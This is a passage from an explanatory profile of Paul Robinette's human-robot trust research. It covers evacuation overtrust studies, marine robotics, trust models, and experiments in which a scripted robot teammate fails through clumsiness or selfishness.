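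Ullrich and colleagues studied how overtrust might build up over time. They asked 110 people to imagine leaving a cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day, participants chose between an enjoyable outing and a dull drive to check that the robot had fed the cat. As the robot kept working, they trusted it more and checked less. In the fourth week it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if they had gone on the outings. Participants' own experience affected them much more than demonstrations or other people's reports did. In the mock fire, by contrast, people's own bad experience had no visible effect on their behavior. The two results may be compatible, because imagining weeks of reliable service is very different from following a robot on one detour before a fire alarm.

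People also follow less readily when they have a reason to stay. In *Nudging or Waiting?*, Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023) gave 20 volunteers three minutes to escape from a burning virtual school while collecting items worth money, all of which they lost if they did not get out in time. One robot kept heading for the exit and came back only when it lost sight of the person, while another stayed close and waited for a signal to leave. The first worked better when people were new to the task, but its advantage disappeared in the second round. Volunteers in the 2016 experiment had nothing to collect and nobody to look for, so they gave up little by following at once.

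A newer experiment by Wagner and colleagues at other universities addresses several of the objections to the mock fire. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, put participants in virtual reality, where a robot shows them around two university buildings. In the first, the robot tells them they may go anywhere and leave through any visible exit. In the second, it makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. It advises participants to hide rather than use nearby exits, then tries to lead them towards a distant exit near the gunman.

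Here following the robot would clearly be a mistake, and participants already know that they are free to leave it. Holbrook and colleagues compare a humanoid robot with a less humanlike one. They also include a comparison that the 2016 experiment lacked, in which the robot announces the emergency and switches itself off, so that the researchers can see what people do without its advice. The paper describes this design but does not report what proportion of participants followed the robot. Wagner (2024), in the summary of a talk titled *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, nevertheless stated firmly that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they should not.

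## What has he studied since the doctorate?

At MIT, Robinette moved from studying robots that guide people to studying robots that play on the same team as people. In Project Aquaticus, mixed teams of autonomous surface vehicles and people in motorised kayaks play capture the flag.

Trusting a robot teammate differs from trusting a robot guide. An evacuee decides within seconds whether to follow the robot and can then watch it all the way to the door. A kayaker who attacks at the other end while a robot defends the flag may not see what the robot is doing, and has to keep deciding whether to leave it there. The kayaker and the robot also share a task, so the robot's goals matter as well as its abilities. Wagner's definition of trust covers both cases.

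### Seven games on the water

*Exploring Human-Robot Trust During Teaming in a Real-World Testbed* (Robinette, Novitzky and colleagues, 2019) reports on seven games from the Aquaticus field study. These used a simpler, half-court version of the game, in which one participant played against one robot instead of in full teams. Participants indicated more trust in robots that behaved more aggressively.

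One plausible reason is that an aggressive robot looks competent. It is visibly trying to win, whereas a cautious robot may look stuck. If so, the finding resembles what the volunteer in Robinette's early simulation said about trusting a robot more because it seemed faster.

However, the result is weak evidence about teammates, because the robot was the opponent. Players depended on it for hardly anything except not hitting the kayak, and an aggressive robot would seem more likely to hit it. The participants may have been reporting how good a player they thought it was, or whether they would want it on their side. There were also only seven games. If each game had produced one vote, and players had chosen between the aggressive and cautious robots at random, the aggressive one would have received at least five votes almost a quarter of the time.

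The setting still improved on the online mazes in one respect, because people shared real water with moving machines and a mistake could have physical consequences.

### What a boat can see

Much of Robinette's marine research concerns the boats themselves. His publications include a 2019 evaluation of sensors for inland waterways, an article on avoiding obstacles from the same year, and a 2021 paper on a perception system that uses a single camera, lidar and marine radar. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. A camera can show a buoy's colour but, on its own, gives only a rough idea of its distance. Radar reaches much further than lidar but shows less detail.

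Another 2021 paper describes RoboWhaler, a robotic vessel for testing autonomy software and collecting data. The Aquaticus team had already published datasets from its games in 2019. On his page, Robinette mentions field experiments in river navigation and says that the marine projects have produced datasets for researchers in human-robot interaction and marine robotics. With such datasets, a group without a boat can test its software on data from real conditions, and two groups can compare their methods on the same stretch of water.

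Trust calibration needs such tests too, because they show what a boat can actually do.

### Models that cannot be compared

At Lowell, Robinette returned to measuring people's trust in robots. In their 2020 survey, Rezaei Khavas and colleagues divided the failures that calibrating trust should prevent into misuse, which comes from trusting a robot too much, and disuse, which comes from trusting it too little. They drew on an earlier meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, which found that the robot's characteristics affect trust most and the person's least.

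Some of the models in the survey estimate trust while people work. One of them, OPTIMo, estimates how much a supervisor trusts a robot. It starts with a probability for each possible level of trust and updates these probabilities as the robot succeeds or fails and as the supervisor takes control. In another model, trust-POMDP, trust is a hidden quantity that the robot must infer. The robot then chooses its actions partly to raise trust when a person relies on it too little and to lower trust when the person relies on it too much.

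The survey's main criticism is that researchers built almost every model for one kind of robot or task. Its examples include Robinette's own evacuation model, which uses weighted matrices for the situation and the robot. A model of supervisors and a model of evacuees have different inputs, so their accuracy can't be compared on a common scale.

Rezaei Khavas and colleagues suggested basing a general model on measures that do not depend on the task, such as bodily signals or games in which people invest money. Robinette's doctoral work gives some reason to doubt the games, since it had concluded that money may be a poor substitute for danger. The survey also called for closer study of how different kinds of trust violation affect people, which became the Lowell group's main experimental subject.

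### A clumsy robot and a selfish one

The Lowell group wanted to know whether a robot teammate does more harm by doing its job badly or by acting in its own interest. Doing the job badly damages performance trust, the belief that a robot is able and reliable. Acting in its own interest damages moral trust, the belief that it is honest and will not act against a person's interests.

Comparing them fairly is difficult because a selfish act may also cost more. If a robot that cheats loses the team 500 points and a robot that blunders loses it 100, people may distrust the cheat simply because of the larger loss. The group therefore designed a search game in which both failures cost the team the same amount. Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2022), in *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment*, give the scores:

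| What the robot collects | Team score | Robot's individual score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 |
| Red circle (performance violation) | −100 | 0 |
| Pink triangle (moral violation) | −100 | +100 |

The person and the robot search separately for ten rounds, and the person cannot see what the robot collects. After each round, the person decides whether to add the robot's score to the team's or discard it, and only then learns what the robot found. This blind choice measures trust. A player who cares only about the team's points has the same reason to discard a red circle as a pink triangle, so if people react differently to the two, the size of the loss cannot explain the difference.

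Players had to infer selfishness from a change in the scores, though, and could reasonably have concluded that a robot that kept picking up pink triangles was bad at recognising shapes rather than selfish. They also had to remember what all three symbols were worth, which the team later saw as a weakness.

About 100 people played this version online and were paid $4 for roughly half an hour. Trivedi and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and report only that the moral violation had a significant effect on trust.

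### From a flat grid to an office on fire

To make the task easier to understand, the group built a three-dimensional office in Unreal Engine, software for making video games. A fire extinguisher replaced the gold star, a fire replaced the red circle, and a "life potion" replaced the pink triangle. Trivedi and colleagues expected people to trust the robot at least as much as in the flat game. Their paper describes the planned experiment and contains no results from the 3D version.

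If the two versions produced similar results, researchers could try out ideas cheaply on the grid before building them in 3D, and eventually with real robots. But the planned comparison changed more than the graphics. The new participants would play in person for a $20 gift card, while the earlier ones had played online for $4. The new objects also have meanings of their own, so a robot that collects fires may seem dangerous, whereas one that collects red circles seems merely inept. Any of these changes could have caused a difference in trust between the two games.

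### The coin game

The group also developed a simpler game in which the only things to collect are gold coins. Nagy (2023) describes and reuses it in *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University. The person and the robot search a maze for coins over seven 30-second rounds. After each round, each of them puts their coins into either a team score or an individual score, without knowing the other's choice. If both choose the team score, the game multiplies their coins together. If only one does, that player loses their coins.

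The robot begins by proposing teamwork and shares its coins for three rounds. From the fourth round, the clumsy version finds no coins to share, while the selfish version finds three to five a round and keeps them. The team earns nothing either way, because multiplying by the robot's contribution of zero gives zero. The selfish version also breaks its word, which is much harder to attribute to a lack of ability.

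According to Nagy, Robinette and colleagues found that the moral violation did more damage overall. People who played with the selfish robot gave it lower trust scores, were less likely to share their coins, and hesitated longer before choosing. People lost more trust in the clumsy robot's competence and more moral trust in the selfish one. The exception was reliability, which the questionnaire counts as part of performance but on which people rated the selfish robot lower.

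### An outside replication

Nagy repeated the experiment with 51 people as part of a larger study. Participants rated the robot on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire that Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed. Of its scales below, the first two measure performance trust and the next three measure moral trust.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Clumsy robot | Selfish robot | p |
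|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 3.61 | 3.26 | 0.295 |
| Competent | 3.90 | 5.05 | 0.004 |
| Ethical | 4.00 | 3.10 | 0.018 |
| Transparent | 3.87 | 3.26 | 0.043 |
| Benevolent | 3.70 | 2.91 | 0.017 |
| Overall | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.590 |

Overall trust hardly differed, contrary to the original result. Nagy points out that the average hid opposite effects, because the selfish robot's ratings rose on competence as much as they fell on morality. This is a good argument for measuring the two kinds of trust separately. It also makes "which hurts more?" harder to answer from an overall score, which depends partly on how many questions of each kind the questionnaire contains.

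The three moral differences are not very secure on their own. With five scales tested at once, a strict correction would require p-values below 0.01, which only the competence result meets. The ratings people gave during the game are more convincing. In the last round, people rated the clumsy robot's honesty at 5.14 out of 7 on average and the selfish robot's at 2.54, and the gap was significant at p < 0.001 in every round with a violation. Their performance ratings in that last round were almost identical, at 3.91 and 3.88. Nagy suggests that people may count selfishness as bad performance in a teammate.

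Nagy also reports no significant difference in how often people kept their coins, but the test was poorly suited to finding one. It compared the percentages from all seven rounds, including the four in which players chose before they had seen any violation. In the last round, 17 of the 28 people with a selfish partner kept their coins, compared with 5 of the 23 with a clumsy one. Comparing those figures directly gives p ≈ 0.01, and the difference was in the same direction in the previous two rounds. On this measure the replication supports Robinette and colleagues better than Nagy's test implies, although it did not reproduce the longer hesitation.

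Nagy cites research on trust between people to explain why an equal loss would have unequal effects. Everyone makes mistakes, so one bad performance reveals little about a person's ability, but people assume that an honest person would never cheat, so one dishonest act seems to reveal character. Players may apply the same reasoning to a robot. A clumsy partner might find coins next time, and sharing would then pay off, while a selfish partner has given no reason to expect a change.

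In the full study of 217 people, the robot also used messages to try to repair the damage. People were more willing to work with it again after it offered compensation than after it apologized (3.95 versus 2.60 out of 7). *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), a journal article on the same comparison, also found that compensation was the most effective response.

### Retaliation and pupils

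Zahra Rezaei Khavas, lead author on the 2020 survey, wrote a doctoral dissertation on these questions with Robinette as advisor. Fretwell (2026) announced its defence for 3 April 2026 and summarised the findings.

The first part was about drones. Their performance influenced trust more than the other factors did, and worse failures reduced trust more. Simulated videos of drone failures gave results similar to real footage when the simulations were accurate. That is encouraging for a research group that relies heavily on simulation, but the comparison was only between two kinds of video. Going from an online experiment to a real building is a much larger step, and Robinette's earlier results had differed between his online experiments and his mock fire, where people had to act.

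In the dissertation, as in the coin game, moral violations reduced trust more than performance violations did. The dissertation also reports that people tend to retaliate against a robot that commits a moral violation. Retaliation is hard to distinguish from caution in a game like this, because a player who keeps their coins both punishes a selfish partner and avoids losing the coins. Letting players hurt the robot at a loss to themselves would separate the two motives.

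Some participants did not consider that a robot might have morals until they had seen it behave badly. This makes moral trust harder to measure before a violation, because a person who has never thought of the robot as honest or dishonest has no belief that the violation could damage.

Rezaei Khavas also compared robots with human teammates. Both kinds of violation reduced trust in robots more than trust in people, and the difference was greater for moral violations. People in the mock fire, however, kept following a robot that had just got lost. These results need not conflict, because the situations differ in many ways. For example, players lose little by ignoring a teammate in a game, and the teammate's failures continue round after round.

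The last part of the dissertation takes up the survey's suggestion of using bodily signals. How long and how often people's pupils dilated differed between the two kinds of violation. Such a signal could track trust without interrupting someone to ask about it. But pupils also widen with surprise and mental effort, and a partner's betrayal may be more surprising than its failure to find a coin. Before a robot could use pupils to estimate trust, researchers would need to show that the difference remains when both events are equally unexpected.

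### Assistants for older adults

Since 2021 Robinette has also worked on systems that people might depend on every day, through AI-CARING, a research institute that develops AI to help older adults, including those with mild cognitive impairment, and their caregivers. The US National Science Foundation funded the institute with $20 million, including $2.4 million for UMass Lowell, according to the university's *$20M NSF Project to Also Grow Education, Employment Opportunities in the Field* (2021). Amazon and Google are its industry sponsors. Bodin reported for the university in 2026 that the institute would wind down that September.

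Robinette works on trust calibration for the institute's smart assistants. He also co-wrote a paper on the ethics of such assistants with five others, including the philosopher Alex John London, the lead author. AI-CARING's *Researchers Highlight Ethical Issues for Developing Future AI Assistants* summarises the paper's arguments.

The paper starts from the idea that relying on a system makes a person vulnerable to it. London's example is that a bad film recommendation hardly matters, but a wrong instruction about medicine could do serious harm. In Robinette's earlier formula for risk, the chance of an error might be the same in both cases, but the loss is far greater in the second. A year of good film recommendations therefore doesn't justify trusting an assistant to manage someone's pills. Users also become more vulnerable to the system as their health declines.

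The authors want designers to make sure that an assistant serves the user's own goals. A relative may want something different, and a company may want to sell the user its products. Privacy raises a similar conflict. A useful assistant needs detailed information about its user and may have to share some of it. But a person who wants their doctor to know that they need an appointment may not want their children to know, or may want to tell only one of them. The authors argue that the user should keep control over these choices.

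They also warn against trusting an assistant too much or too little. Robinette made the same point about robots in general in the abstract of an Oregon State University seminar, *Building Trustworthy, Fieldable Robotics*. He wrote that too much trust leads people to expect flawless performance, while too little leads them to under-use a system.

Calibration is especially hard in this setting because the user may gradually lose the ability to notice the assistant's mistakes. Relatives might notice them, but may themselves trust the assistant too much. Jason Borenstein, a coauthor, describes a family that installs a system and goes home believing their relative is safe when that may not be true. Warnings that only the user sees would not correct the family's mistake.
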